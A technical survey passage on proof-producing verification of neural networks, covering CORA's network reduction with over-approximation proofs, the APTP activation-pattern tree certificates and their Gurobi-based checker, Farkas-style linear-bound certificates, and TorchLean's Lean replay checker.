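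Image classifiers with convolutional layers, which apply the same weights to every part of the picture, shrink especially well because neighbouring pixels often have similar values. For one such classifier, CORA compressed 784 input pixels to 28 on average, and the total time fell from 4.59 seconds to 0.78. On one ACAS Xu property, 61% of the neurons remained and the time fell from 7.38 seconds to 4.21. CORA could thus verify most of these images quickly without reduction, and the tests don't show whether reduction lets it answer harder queries.

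A reduced network can be very small and still be useless for verification. Ladner and Althoff mention an earlier method that shrinks ACAS Xu networks to 10 neurons, but its output ranges have a radius of up to 10¹⁷, which is too wide to prove anything. The leading tools have not widely adopted reduction. The CORA team's description of its 2026 competition entry, which Ladner and colleagues reproduce, does not mention it.

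### What merging can save in a ReLU network

For certificates, the number of splits matters more than the number of neurons, and merging by range saves fewer splits than the percentages suggest. Only unstable neurons need splits. Their outputs range from 0 to some positive number, so merging by range can remove them only if that number is small. In the running example, all three neurons are active for every allowed input, so the reduction saves no splits.

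The ReLU version of the 6 × 200 network is consistent with this. With ε = 0.005, between 55% and 56% of its neurons remained whether the tolerance was 0.1 or 0.0001. Ladner and Althoff explain that most of the removed neurons had only negative sums, so they were inactive throughout. Marabou's preprocessing already removes inactive neurons, but without a proof. A proof of the reduction could at least cover that step, because an inactive neuron has the range [0, 0] and removing it loses no precision.

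Removing a stable neuron still makes each step of the certificate smaller. Marabou's current encoding has about two equations per ReLU, so each removal shortens every vector by about two numbers. But the intervals can make stable neurons in later layers unstable, and the verifier may then need more splits. Only experiments can show which effect is larger.

### Joining two proofs

*Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* supplies the missing proof for CORA's method. Researchers behind Marabou and CORA wrote it together and presented it at a symposium in Zagreb in July 2025. Elboher, Isac and colleagues (2026) call the work preliminary in the proceedings version, an extended abstract.

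Let *N* be the original network, *N*′ the reduced one, *P* the allowed inputs and *Q* the forbidden outputs. Because of its intervals, *N*′ assigns a set of outputs to each input, so UNSAT for *N*′ means that for every *x* in *P*, the set *N*′(*x*) contains no element of *Q*. The framework rests on one rule with two premises:

1. If the query (*N*′, *P*, *Q*) is UNSAT, then (*N*, *P*, *Q*) is UNSAT.
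2. The query (*N*′, *P*, *Q*) is UNSAT.

Together, the two premises imply that (*N*, *P*, *Q*) is UNSAT. This inference is logically trivial, but it allows different programs to prove the two premises. The proof of premise 1 is called the *over-approximation proof*. Marabou's usual proof tree is enough for premise 2. In principle, one could also combine another proof-producing verifier with another reduction method, provided that the method has its own proof rule.

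The algorithm delays both proofs for as long as possible:

1. Build a reduced network.
2. Run a verifier on it without producing certificates.
3. If the answer is SAT, try the counterexample on the original network. If it is genuine, return it.
4. If the answer is UNSAT, generate the over-approximation proof, then solve the reduced query again with a proof-producing verifier. If both succeed, return UNSAT with the two proofs.
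5. Otherwise, refine the reduced network and go back to step 2.

The method therefore produces no proofs in rounds that end in a spurious counterexample. Step 2 can also use any verifier, including fast ones such as α,β-CROWN that produce no certificates.

This freedom is of limited use because Marabou has to solve the same query again in step 4 with its relaxations turned off. α,β-CROWN may prove in seconds that a reduced network is safe, while Marabou may still run out of time on it. The algorithm then refines the network and gives Marabou a larger, more precise one, which might need fewer splits but could just as well be harder to verify. As printed, the algorithm would also loop forever if the proof still failed after it had restored every neuron, so an implementation would need to stop there and return the answer without a certificate.

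### The over-approximation proof

The proof goes through the network layer by layer. It uses a chain of networks *N*₀, *N*₁, and so on, in which each network has one more reduced layer than the one before, and the last is *N*′. Four rules connect them:

- *Start.* *N*₀ is the original network with the interval [0, 0] added to every constant. This changes nothing, so *N*(*x*) is the only element of *N*₀(*x*).
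- *First layer.* Given a box that contains all allowed inputs, *N*₀(*x*) is contained in *N*₁(*x*).
- *Later layers.* If *Nₖ*₊₁ results from *Nₖ* by the merging formula, then *Nₖ*(*x*) is contained in *Nₖ*₊₁(*x*) for every allowed *x*.
- *Conclusion.* *N*(*x*) is therefore an element of *N*′(*x*). If *N*′(*x*) contains no forbidden output, *N*(*x*) is not forbidden.

The rule for later layers holds because a merge changes only two neighbouring layers. The neurons that remain compute the same values as before, and the new interval contains whatever the removed neurons contributed. So every value that could enter the next activation function before the merge can still enter it. The layers after that are unchanged, so a larger set of inputs to them produces a larger set of outputs.

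The checker receives the original query and the final reduced network, and can construct the networks in between. At each layer, it confirms that the remaining weights and constants match the originals and recomputes the intervals from the deleted weights. In the running example, it confirms that the weight 2 is still there and that −[0.4, 0.5] − [0.3, 0.4] is [−0.9, −0.7].

None of this involves search. A digit classifier with 784 inputs and seven layers of 250 neurons has about 570,000 weights, and the checker needs only a few operations for each. That is few enough that it can use slow, exact arithmetic, as the framework's designers suggest.

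### Turning the reduced network into a Marabou query

The framework offers two ways to encode the intervals for Marabou. One replaces the equation for a neuron's sum by a pair of inequalities, which for the running example are

*y* ≥ 2*h*₁ − 0.9 and *y* ≤ 2*h*₁ − 0.7

The other keeps the equation and turns the interval into an extra input with its own bounds:

*y* = 2*h*₁ + *p*, with −0.9 ≤ *p* ≤ −0.7

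Ladner and Althoff had already suggested the extra input as a way to export reduced networks to other verifiers. The first encoding adds inequalities, while the second adds variables, but they are nearly the same in a certificate. Farkas vectors combine equations with bounds, so each inequality must first become an equation with an extra bounded variable, which plays much the same role as *p*.

Suppose again that outputs of 0 and below are forbidden. With the extra input, and with *b*₁ for the sum that enters the first neuron, the reduced query has two equations:

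*x* − *b*₁ = 0

*y* − 2*h*₁ − *p* = 0

The first equation gives *b*₁ ≥ 0.6, and a ReLU lemma then gives *h*₁ ≥ 0.6. The left-hand side of the second equation is therefore at most 0 − 1.2 + 0.9 = −0.3, so it cannot be 0. The certificate consists of the ReLU lemma and the vector (0, 1).

For the original network, the same argument takes four equations and three lemmas, since it also needs upper bounds for *h*₂ and *h*₃. The reduction moves this extra work into the over-approximation proof, which relies on the ranges of the same two neurons.

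The translation can also introduce mistakes, and the paper's own example contains one. It merges three of five hidden neurons and correctly obtains the interval [−0.55, −0.45]. The two remaining neurons contribute −5 × [0.18, 0.22] + [1.4, 2], which is [0.3, 1.1]. The output range should therefore be [−0.25, 0.65], but the paper gives [−0.05, 0.45]. This error alone would be harmless, because both ranges include negative outputs, which are forbidden.

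However, the paper then gives the interval to encode as [−0.05, 0.45], when it should be [−0.55, −0.45]. With the wrong interval, the output could never fall below 0.3 − 0.05 = 0.25, so Marabou would return UNSAT with a valid certificate even if the original network could produce a negative output. The error is in an illustration and does not affect the method, but it shows that a checker must also compare the query Marabou solved with the reduced network in the over-approximation proof.

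### Who checks the ranges?

The over-approximation proof holds only if the ranges of the removed neurons contain every value those neurons can take on any allowed input, so checking sample inputs is not enough. The framework's theorem on merging includes this requirement, but the printed rule for later layers omits it.

A checker that applied the printed rule literally could accept a false answer. Suppose a bug makes the verifier compute a range of 0.1 to 0.2 for both *h*₂ and *h*₃. The formula then gives [−0.4, −0.2], and the reduced network outputs at least 1.2 − 0.4 = 0.8. If outputs of 0.55 and below are forbidden, Marabou can prove UNSAT. Every weight and interval agrees with the formula, but the original network outputs 0.5 when *x* is 0.6.

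The checker therefore has to establish the ranges itself, most simply by repeating the interval propagation from the input box onwards. This takes about as much computation as checking the weights. *TorchLean* (2026), a formalisation of neural networks in the Lean proof assistant, includes a sound core of interval propagation that a developer could build on.

Repeating the propagation works only if the verifier used plain intervals too. The framework assumes this because it is limited to boxes. CORA's ranges are tighter because it takes a single interval step from a zonotope, whereas a chain of interval steps accumulates error at every layer. In a deep network, plain intervals may soon be so wide that few neurons qualify for merging. The large reductions Ladner and Althoff measured may therefore not carry over to the version with proofs.

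Certifying the zonotope ranges instead would bring back the original problem, because zonotopes rely on relaxations and Marabou's certificates have no rule for those.

Plain intervals also limit what the reduced network can prove. Interval propagation gives the same output range for both networks, 0.3 to 0.9 in the running example, because it replaces *h*₂ and *h*₃ by their ranges in both. Reduction can therefore help only on queries that intervals alone cannot settle. In the example with forbidden outputs up to 0.35, intervals fail, but exact reasoning about *h*₁ and *h*₃, with an interval only for *h*₂, succeeds.

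The 2019 merging method would not need proven ranges. Its safety depends on the weights, the direction of each neuron and each layer's inputs being non-negative. An over-approximation proof for it would mostly compare weights and would not need interval propagation. But the copying step would first make the network up to four times larger, and the results on ACAS Xu show how much of the benefit this can remove. Freezing in NARv, by contrast, needs proven ranges, as CORA's method does.

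### How far the framework goes

One over-approximation proof can serve several queries, because the chain of inclusions involves the allowed inputs but not the forbidden outputs. In their work on proof minimization, Isac and colleagues divided each robustness query about a digit classifier into nine, one for each wrong digit, for a total of 189. If the nine queries for each image shared a reduced network, 21 over-approximation proofs would cover all 189. Ladner and Althoff note that a reduced network stays valid on every part of its input region, so a verifier that splits the region into smaller boxes would not need a new proof for each box.

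It is unknown whether any of this makes certificates smaller in practice. The framework's designers expect it to, because reduced networks have fewer neurons, but they leave to future work implementing it and measuring proof size, verification time and checking time on realistic benchmarks. No such results appear to have followed. Three of the five designers also contributed to work on proof minimization that came out later in 2025, but that work does not involve reducing the network.

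Their longer-term plans include clause learning and *residual reasoning*, a technique from *Neural Network Verification using Residual Reasoning* (2022). After a spurious counterexample, the basic loop searches the refined network from the beginning, whereas residual reasoning skips the parts of the search already ruled out on the coarser network. They also suggest writing their merging rules in a special-purpose language that other researchers designed for proving bounding methods correct.

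The framework certifies the removal of neurons, but it adds nothing to what Marabou can certify about the neurons that remain. Relaxation lines are still unavailable in step 4, and reduction is no substitute for them. The network in the earlier example adds *n* copies of ReLU(*x*₁ − *x*₂) + ReLU(*x*₂ − *x*₁), where each copy outputs at most 1 and totals of *n* + 0.5 or more are forbidden. Replacing any single neuron by the interval [0, 1] lets its copy contribute 2 and the total reach *n* + 1, even though all 2*n* neurons have the same range, 0 to 1, and so look like ideal candidates for merging. The reduced query is then SAT with a spurious counterexample. The algorithm has to restore every neuron it removed, which leaves Marabou with the original network and a proof tree of at least 2ⁿ leaves.

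## Recording the search tree and solving its leaves again

A certificate can leave out the abstraction's reasoning if the checker can redo it. Duong and colleagues (NeurIPS 2025) record only the verifier's case splits, regardless of which abstraction closed each branch, and their checker solves the branches again.

### What the verifier records

Duong and colleagues call their format APTP, short for *activation pattern tree proof*. It works with verifiers that do branch and bound by splitting on neurons. Whenever the verifier closes a case, it writes the neuron phases that define the case into the certificate. Recording adds very little overhead because the search does not change.

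The paper's example is a network with two inputs, four hidden neurons and two outputs. The input *x*₁ lies between −2 and 2, *x*₂ lies between −1 and 1, and the property requires *y*₁ > *y*₂. The forbidden outputs are therefore those with *y*₁ ≤ *y*₂. Bounds on the whole query are inconclusive, so the verifier splits on neuron 4, and the inactive half closes at once. In the active half it splits on neuron 2, where the inactive case closes, and then on neuron 1, where both cases close. The certificate lists four leaves:

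| Leaf | Line in the certificate | Meaning | Activity patterns covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | `(and (< N_4 0))` | 4 inactive | 8 |
| 5 | `(and (< N_2 0) (>= N_4 0))` | 2 inactive, 4 active | 4 |
| 6 | `(and (>= N_2 0) (>= N_1 0) (>= N_4 0))` | 1, 2 and 4 active | 2 |
| 7 | `(and (>= N_2 0) (< N_1 0) (>= N_4 0))` | 1 inactive, 2 and 4 active | 2 |

The missing numbers 1, 2 and 4 belong to the nodes where the verifier split. Together the leaves cover all 16 activity patterns of four neurons, each exactly once. Neuron 3 does not appear because the verifier never split on it.

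The rest of the file declares the variables and gives the limits on inputs and outputs. It contains no bounds and no weights, since the checker reads the weights from the network. A certificate with 230 leaves that list 20 phases each would have 4,600 conditions and take up about 60 kilobytes. By comparison, Marabou's certificates for the small ACAS Xu networks held 53,145 vectors on average, even after Isac and colleagues minimised them.

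The format also works with clause learning. NeuralSAT may close a leaf because a clause learned from an earlier dead end rules it out. That clause follows from the query, so the leaf contains no counterexample. The checker can confirm this without being given the clause, but it has to redo the work that produced the clause.

### What the checker does

The checker first confirms that the tree is complete, meaning that both branches of every split are present. It can do this by finding a neuron that occurs in every leaf, sorting the leaves by that neuron's phase, and repeating the test within each group. In the example, neuron 4 occurs in all four leaves. Only leaf 3 is in the inactive group. Neuron 2 occurs in the other three leaves, so the checker sorts them by its phase next. If a bug had made the verifier drop leaf 5, the group with neuron 4 active and neuron 2 inactive would be empty,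 and the checker would reject the certificate.

Next, the checker translates the query into a *mixed-integer program*, a set of linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. Each unstable neuron gets a variable *p*, which is 1 if the neuron is active and 0 if it is inactive. If *z* is the sum that enters the neuron, *f* its output, and *l* and *u* the limits on *z*, the constraints are

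*f* ≥ 0, *f* ≥ *z*, *f* ≤ *pu* and *f* ≤ *z* − *l*(1 − *p*)

The constraints force *f* to equal *z* when *p* = 1 and 0 when *p* = 0, so the encoding is exact. For each leaf, the checker adds the leaf's listed phases and uses Gurobi, a commercial optimisation program, to test whether any solution exists. It accepts the certificate if no leaf has a solution.

Solvers of this kind normally begin by letting each *p* take any value between 0 and 1, which turns the problem into an ordinary linear program. Multiplying the third constraint by −*l*/(*u* − *l*) and the fourth by *u*/(*u* − *l*), then adding them, makes *p* cancel:

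*f* ≤ *u*(*z* − *l*)/(*u* − *l*)

This is the upper line of the linear relaxation. Marabou's checker cannot derive it from its constraints, but here it follows from the encoding. The solver therefore has an abstraction even though the certificate contains none.

A proof tree without the lines needs at least 2ⁿ leaves for the network that adds *n* copies of ReLU(*x*₁ − *x*₂) + ReLU(*x*₂ − *x*₁). An APTP certificate needs only one leaf, because the linear program already limits the total to *n* without Gurobi fixing any phases.

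The checker has to compute *l* and *u* itself. A range that is too narrow is as dangerous here as in the verifier, because the constraints may then exclude a real counterexample.

A leaf reduces to a simple linear program only if it fixes every unstable neuron. Duong and colleagues argue that their checker is exact because every leaf reduces this way, but leaf 3 in the example fixes one neuron out of four, and in the experiments a leaf typically left hundreds undecided. For these leaves, Gurobi has to run its own branch and bound on the remaining phases. The answer is still exact if Gurobi works correctly, but the checker has to search, which Marabou's checker never does.

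### Making the checker faster

Duong and colleagues added three optimisations. Before the checker checks any leaf, it estimates the range of every neuron, layer by layer, then tries to narrow the ranges of the unstable ones by optimising their limits. Each neuron found to be stable over the whole input region gets a plain linear constraint and no longer needs a *p*.

The tree can also shrink during checking. Once the checker has refuted a leaf, it tries the parent, the larger case before the last split. If the parent has no solution either, the checker can skip the leaf's sibling and move up another level. For example, after refuting leaf 6, it drops the condition on neuron 1. If no counterexample exists with neurons 2 and 4 active, it can skip leaf 7. A failed attempt takes extra time but cannot lead to a wrong answer.

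Finally, the leaves are independent of one another, so the checker can work on many of them in parallel.

Fixing stable neurons let the checker finish 36% more queries, skipping siblings 5% more, and both together 46% more. With both, no certificate required more than 1,000 leaf problems, whereas one had required more than 10,000 without them. The most common number of undecided neurons in a problem fell from about 400 to about 100.

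### Results on 400 queries

The evaluation used 16 image classifiers. For each one, Duong and colleagues drew random robustness properties until they had 25 that held, so the set probably contains no property that every verifier fails to prove. A tool had 1,000 seconds to prove each property and to write and check the certificate.

| | Fully connected | Convolutional | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Networks | 8 | 8 | 16 |
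| Neurons | 64 to 3,072 | 320 to 3,920 | |
| Parameters | 27,000 to 1.7 million | 41,000 to 180,000 | |
| Queries | 200 | 200 | 400 |
| Solved and checked, NeuralSAT with the APTP checker | 186 | 177 | 363 |
| Solved and checked, Marabou with its own checker | 69 | 1 | 70 |

The last two rows compare pairs of programs. Much of the gap probably arises before either checker starts, because NeuralSAT runs on a GPU and can use all its abstractions, while Marabou has to turn its relaxations off when it produces certificates.

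A second comparison, in the slides for their talk, tests the checkers alone. Duong and colleagues added APTP recording to Marabou and extracted certificates for 54 queries that Marabou had proved. Marabou's checker took up to 785 seconds per query, and the APTP checker took at most 38. Marabou's checker apparently had a mean of 204 seconds and a median of 4, compared with 9 and 3 for the APTP checker. The slides label the means as medians and the medians as means, but the 785-second query alone puts the mean of Marabou's 54 times above 14 seconds, so it cannot be 4.

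The parent test is one likely reason why solving the leaves again is faster than adding up multiples that the verifier has already found. Marabou often has to split because its certificates cannot use the upper lines. Gurobi can use them, so it may refute a whole subtree at once, while Marabou's checker has to visit every leaf and every lemma. If the comparison did not already use minimised certificates, using them would narrow the gap.

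Duong and colleagues also ran the checker on certificates from α,β-CROWN with two different rules for choosing splits, and from NeuralSAT with and without a step that looks for stable neurons. Each of these four configurations proved between 337 and 400 of the queries, and the checker accepted between 93.7% and 99.4% of its certificates. Duong and colleagues don't report which verifier produced the lowest or highest acceptance rate.

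A configuration can have a higher acceptance rate without producing better certificates, because if it proves only the easier queries, it never produces the certificates that are hardest to check. Even so, the results support the claim that one checker can check certificates from verifiers with quite different algorithms. At the lower rate, the checker does not confirm about one certificate in 16. Duong and colleagues say that large trees and hard leaves both add to the computation checking requires, and note that checking failed for some small trees because the problems at their leaves were too complex.

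### Tree size against leaf difficulty

A query can have many valid trees. One example is the network *y* = ReLU(*x*₁ − *x*₂) + ReLU(*x*₁ + *x*₂ − 1), with inputs between 0 and 1 and outputs of 1.2 or more forbidden. The verifier closes this query with three leaves, each a linear program with no solution. A certificate with no splits is also valid, but the linear program for the whole query allows outputs up to 1.5, so Gurobi may have to find the splits itself. If so, it solves the same three cases plus the two larger ones it had to divide, five linear programs in total.

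A leaf with *k* undecided neurons has up to 2ᵏ activity patterns. Splitting it once gives two leaves with up to 2ᵏ⁻¹ patterns each, so in the worst case the total work stays the same. The split still helps in practice because two processors can share the work, and the verifier's search has already shown that splitting on this neuron makes progress.

The two verifiers make this exchange differently. The table covers the better configuration of each.

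| Verifier | Leaves, mean | Leaves, median | Undecided neurons, mean | Undecided neurons, median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeuralSAT | 95 | 36 | 601 | 545 |
| α,β-CROWN | 230 | 180 | 414 | 179 |

At the median, α,β-CROWN's trees have five times as many leaves as NeuralSAT's, and its leaf problems have a third as many undecided neurons. Duong and colleagues suggest that NeuralSAT could produce larger trees on purpose, since many easy leaves are better suited to parallel checking than a few hard ones. Developers could also use the fastest strategy while a network is still changing, and switch to one that is easier to check once all its properties hold.

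The checker's leaves are harder to solve than necessary because it looks for stable neurons only once, for the whole query. A verifier such as α,β-CROWN computes new ranges after each split, but the checker treats a neuron as undecided even if an earlier split has made it stable. Duong and colleagues propose repeating the search for stable neurons in separate parts of the tree. They would also like a solver that reuses its work from one leaf to the next, which they say Gurobi does not support.

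### When the verifier needs no splits

Strong bounds can prove a property without any split. The tree is then a single leaf with no phases, so the checker has to solve the original query, which the tree does nothing to simplify. This happens often. SuperSimple, which never splits, proved 544 properties in the 2026 competition.

*Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances* (2026) classifies verifiers by the evidence they construct and treats single-pass verification as a separate type. For a verifier that divides the region, the evidence is a set of parts that cover the region and a bound on each part. APTP keeps only the parts, so when there is just one part, as in single-pass verification, it keeps none of the evidence.

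The difficulty of that one leaf depends on how the verifier computed its bound. If it used a plain CROWN pass, Gurobi can refute the leaf without trying any phases. For the same neuron ranges, a linear program finds the best possible combination of relaxation lines, so its bound is at least as tight as CROWN's. This still takes much more computation than the original pass. The checker has to compute the ranges and then solve a linear program as large as the network, whereas CROWN needs only matrix multiplications, which a GPU performs quickly.

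Checking is harder when the verifier used something the checker lacks, such as a multi-neuron bound, a cutting plane or a narrower range for some neuron. The linear program may then have solutions that the verifier excluded, and Gurobi has to search through the phases of all the unstable neurons in the network. The verifier could finish in seconds and still produce a certificate that takes more than an hour to check. Forcing a few extra splits would divide the problem but would not restore the missing bound.

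Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer's *NeuralSAT* describes a version of their verifier that can produce such trees in another way. For networks with small fully connected layers, this version tries solving a mixed-integer program before splitting. When that succeeds, a certificate with one leaf would make the checker solve much the same problem again with Gurobi, which NeuralSAT also uses. The check could expose a mistake in NeuralSAT's own code but probably not one in Gurobi.

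Verifiers that split the input region, as NeuralSAT does for networks with few inputs, leave no neuron phases to record either. Duong and colleagues left ACAS Xu out of their tests because verifiers could solve it without splitting on neurons, although Marabou's developers have used that benchmark most. The scheme would extend naturally to trees of input boxes, since the checker would only have to confirm that the boxes cover the region and then solve each one.

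### Network sizes and the code to trust

The largest networks for which the checker has confirmed certificates are a convolutional one with 3,920 neurons and a fully connected one with 1.7 million parameters. Isac and colleagues tested Picid on networks with up to 1,024 neurons, and the minimised Marabou certificates covered networks with up to 1,750. APTP has thus handled networks roughly twice as large as detailed certificates have, but its larger advantage is that it can handle more queries at a given size.

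Verifiers without certificates still handle much larger networks. Duong and colleagues ran NeuralSAT on competition networks with up to 68 million parameters, 40 times as many as in the largest network with a checked certificate. The checker doesn't support residual networks, which have shortcuts between layers. Duong and colleagues call this a straightforward engineering limitation, and nothing in the method suggests otherwise. Supporting sigmoid functions and the products in transformers is more than an engineering problem, because linear constraints with whole-number variables cannot describe them exactly.

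The checker consists of about 800 lines of Python, 600 for the core and 200 for the optimisations, compared with about 20,000 in a leading verifier. But checking each leaf depends on Gurobi, which is much larger and closed-source. Duong and colleagues respond that proof checkers commonly trust a few external tools, and that a user could run several solvers in case one has errors. This is reasonable protection against a bug in a single solver, but it wouldn't catch a mistake in the ranges or in the translation of the network, since all the solvers would receive the same constraints.

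Duong and colleagues describe the checking algorithm as proven correct, but their evidence for the program itself is weaker. They tested it with CrossHair, a tool that explores possible paths through Python code. They first reduced the program to about 100 lines, removed the optimisations and replaced the call to Gurobi with a made-up condition on the numbers in each leaf. CrossHair followed 58 paths before it timed out, and on all of them the program accepted a certificate exactly when all its leaves passed. This tests the loop over the leaves, but not the encoding of the network, the neuron ranges or the code that skips siblings.

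*Incremental Certificate Learning for Hybrid Neural Network Verification* (2025) proposes that solvers export Farkas vectors as evidence, which a small program then checks with exact fractions. Checking time grows in proportion to the number of non-zero coefficients and the length of the fractions. If APTP used this design, every split that Gurobi makes inside a leaf would become part of the tree, and each new leaf would get a vector. Someone would have to run the slow solver once, and everyone after that could check the result with the small program.

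The certificate would then no longer be small. *TorchLean* also produces larger files, because it stores bounds for every part of the input region. This keeps the optimiser out of the trusted base, but checking time grows with the number of parts. Farkas vectors for APTP leaves would also not be enough on their own, because the constraints they combine contain the limits *l* and *u*, which need separate evidence.

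## Certificates for linear bounds

A certificate can supply the missing evidence for the limits *l* and *u* by covering the whole bound calculation, from the input box to the final bound. It stores each neuron's range, the slopes of its bounding lines and the multipliers for any splits, and the checker confirms each step in order.

If a verifier takes 50 gradient steps to tighten the bound on one part of the region, the certificate needs only the final slopes, and the checker makes one pass instead of 50.

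*Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances* classifies the evidence behind a CROWN run as a *dual certificate*, a set of multipliers that combine the relaxation's constraints into a bound.

### The two-neuron example as a certificate

Take again the network

*y* = ReLU(*x*₁ − *x*₂) + ReLU(*x*₂ − *x*₁)

with both inputs between 0 and 1 and outputs of 1.5 or more forbidden. Let *z*₁ and *z*₂ be the two sums, and *f*₁ and *f*₂ the outputs of the two neurons. The certificate first gives a range of −1 to 1 for each sum, which the checker confirms with one interval step. It then lists five facts, each with a multiplier:

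| Fact | Multiplier | Why the checker accepts it |
|---|---|---|
| *y* = *f*₁ + *f*₂ | 1 | Part of the network |
| *f*₁ ≤ (*z*₁ + 1)/2 | 1 | Upper line for the range −1 to 1 |
| *f*₂ ≤ (*z*₂ + 1)/2 | 1 | Upper line for the range −1 to 1 |
| *z*₁ = *x*₁ − *x*₂ | 1/2 | Part of the network |
| *z*₂ = *x*₂ − *x*₁ | 1/2 | Part of the network |

The last two facts imply *z*₁ + *z*₂ = 0. When the checker adds everything up, only *y* ≤ 1 remains, which contradicts *y* ≥ 1.5.

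Marabou's checker would reject the two upper lines. To accept them, a Farkas checker needs one extra rule:

*If f = ReLU(z) and l ≤ z ≤ u, then f ≤ cz + d, provided that cl + d ≥ ReLU(l) and cu + d ≥ ReLU(u).*

The rule is valid because the graph of the ReLU only bends upwards, so a line that is on or above the graph at both ends of a range is on or above it everywhere in between. In the example, (*z* + 1)/2 is 0 at −1 and 1 at 1, so it meets the graph at both ends. The rule needs no division, and it also accepts a line that is slightly higher than necessary.

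If the verifier had given too narrow a range, the checker would have rejected the certificate at the interval step, before checking any line.

Storing more in a certificate can reduce the checker's computation. For a digit classifier with seven layers of 250 neurons, storing two limits and one slope per neuron takes 5,250 numbers, but the checker has to redo all the backward substitutions. Storing every coefficient takes about 2.6 million numbers, and the checker can then confirm the steps in any order, or many at once.

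### Certificates in exact fractions

Gokavarapu (2025), in *Proof-Carrying PWL Verification for ReLU Networks*, proposes a general format for calculations like the one in the table ("PWL" stands for piecewise linear). Write all the known constraints as *Av* ≤ *b*, where *v* lists the variables and each equation counts as two inequalities. An *entailment certificate* for a new inequality *c*ᵀ*v* ≤ τ is a vector λ of fractions with

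λ ≥ 0, λᵀ*A* = *c*ᵀ and λᵀ*b* ≤ τ

The first condition makes λ a valid set of weights for adding the inequalities, the second gives the sum the required left-hand side, and the third makes its right-hand side small enough. In the example, *c* selects *y* and τ is 1. A Farkas vector is the special case in which *c* is zero and λᵀ*b* is negative. The checker needs only multiplication, addition and comparison, which it can do exactly because every entry is a fraction.

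Each range in the calculation has its own entailment certificates, one for each limit. The upper lines are added as constraints. Gokavarapu proves that the upper line, *f* ≥ 0, *f* ≥ *z* and the limits on *z* together define a triangle with corners (*l*, 0), (0, 0) and (*u*, *u*). This is the smallest convex shape that contains the graph of the ReLU over that range.

The format also needs only a limited number of multipliers. If a system of constraints in *d* variables has no solution, some Farkas vector with at most *d* + 1 non-zero entries proves it. The digit classifier above has 4,294 variables, counting 784 inputs, 10 outputs and two variables per neuron, so 4,295 multipliers are enough for any leaf. But this bound does not limit the length of each fraction, and exact fractions tend to get longer as a calculation passes through the layers.

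Gokavarapu's companion paper, *Incremental Certificate Learning for Hybrid Neural Network Verification*, describes a verifier that would produce such certificates. It would start with relaxations, reason exactly about a few neurons where the relaxations fail, and split the query if that fails too. A *merge* rule then combines bounds proved on separate branches into one bound for their parent. For instance, if *y* ≤ 1.1 on one half of a region and *y* ≤ 1.2 on the other, then *y* ≤ 1.2 on the whole region.

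Neither proposal has been implemented. The first consists of definitions, proofs and worked examples, and the second outlines an experiment on competition benchmarks but makes no performance claims. It is therefore unknown how large these certificates would be for a realistic network, or how long exact checking would take.

### TorchLean: repeating the run in a proof assistant

*TorchLean* goes further and includes a working certificate checker written in Lean 4. Lean 4 is a programming language in which users can also write proofs, which a small trusted program called the kernel checks. TorchLean represents a network as a graph with one node per operation, and uses the same graph to run the network, compute bounds and check certificates. Huan Zhang, first author of the 2018 CROWN paper, is one of its developers.

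An external verifier can write its results to a file that gives, for each node,

- an interval that contains its values
- a lower and an upper bound, each a linear function of the network's inputs
- the slopes of the lower lines, if the node is a ReLU
- optionally, a label for each neuron as active, inactive or undecided.

TorchLean does not trust any of these numbers. Its checker goes through the nodes from the inputs to the outputs and does the following:

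1. It confirms that the node exists in the graph, that the dimensions match, and that it has already processed every node that feeds into this one.
2. It recomputes the node's bounds from those earlier nodes with its own rules and compares them with the file, after rounding both to a fixed grid.
3. After the last node, it confirms that the output bounds imply the property. For a classifier, the lower bound on the right class's score must exceed the upper bound on every other score.

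If any step fails, the property counts as unverified.

This *replay* design keeps the checker simple but limits what a certificate can prove. An interval bound in the file may be looser than the one the checker computes, but not tighter, and a linear bound has to match the checker's. A better bounding method in the verifier therefore doesn't help unless the checker has a rule for it.

As described, TorchLean's format cannot certify a split on an undecided neuron, which is the kind of split that α,β-CROWN relies on for image classifiers. In β-CROWN, β is a multiplier that makes use of a split, but in TorchLean's format it is only a label, and the checker accepts "inactive" only if the neuron's interval already lies at or below zero. Suppose a verifier splits the two-neuron example and takes the first neuron as inactive. The interval for *z*₁ over the input box still runs from −1 to 1, so the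 checker would reject the label.

TorchLean has two families of certificates. *Node-wise* certificates cover the whole input region with one set of bounds. *Leaf* certificates divide the region into parts and give a set of bounds for each part, and the checker also confirms that the parts cover the region. The earlier network

*y* = ReLU(*x*₁ − *x*₂) + ReLU(*x*₁ + *x*₂ − 1)

with outputs of 1.2 or more forbidden needs a leaf certificate, because its bound over the whole region is 1.5. Two leaves are enough if the verifier cuts the region at *x*₁ = 0.8:

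| Leaf | Range of both sums | Upper line for each neuron | Sum of the two lines | Largest value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *x*₁ from 0 to 0.8 | −1 to 0.8 | 4(*z* + 1)/9 | 4(2*x*₁ + 1)/9 | about 1.16 |
| *x*₁ from 0.8 to 1 | −0.2 to 1 | (5*z* + 1)/6 | (10*x*₁ − 3)/6 | about 1.17 |

Both values are below 1.2, so no input produces a forbidden output.

A leaf takes far more space for a larger network. For the digit classifier with seven layers of 250 neurons, storing two linear functions of 784 inputs for every neuron takes about 2.7 million numbers per leaf. In principle, the format could omit most of these numbers, because the checker recomputes them from the slopes.

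### What TorchLean proves and what it has shown so far

TorchLean's developers distinguish between claims proved in Lean, claims checked by a program written in Lean, and assumptions:

| Status | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Proved | Interval propagation encloses every value in the network, for the supported operations. Bounding rules for linear relaxations, for some operations. Translation of simple networks into graphs. |
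| Checked on each run | The structure of the certificate, the recomputed bounds and the final property. |
| Assumed | The export of networks and properties from the standard file formats. Agreement between the arithmetic of real hardware and the arithmetic in the proofs. |

The paper's two whole-network theorems are about intervals. For linear bounds, it gives a soundness result for the lines around a single ReLU and lists what the checker must confirm. A checked result is also weaker than a proved one, because Lean's kernel cannot verify calculations with the ordinary floating-point numbers the checker used in the competition-style tests.

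Those tests covered 30 queries about fully connected digit classifiers:

| Program | Method | Properties proved | Time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TorchLean | Intervals | 0 | 6.05 |
| TorchLean | CROWN | 6 | 22.60 |
| TorchLean | CROWN with imported slopes | 6 | 14.21 |
| External verifier, CPU | α-CROWN | 13 | 8.39 |
| External verifier, GPU | α-CROWN | 13 | 7.67 |

The external results would count as TorchLean results only after the Lean checker replayed them, and TorchLean does not report such a replay. At least seven properties that α-CROWN proved therefore have no corresponding Lean-checked result.

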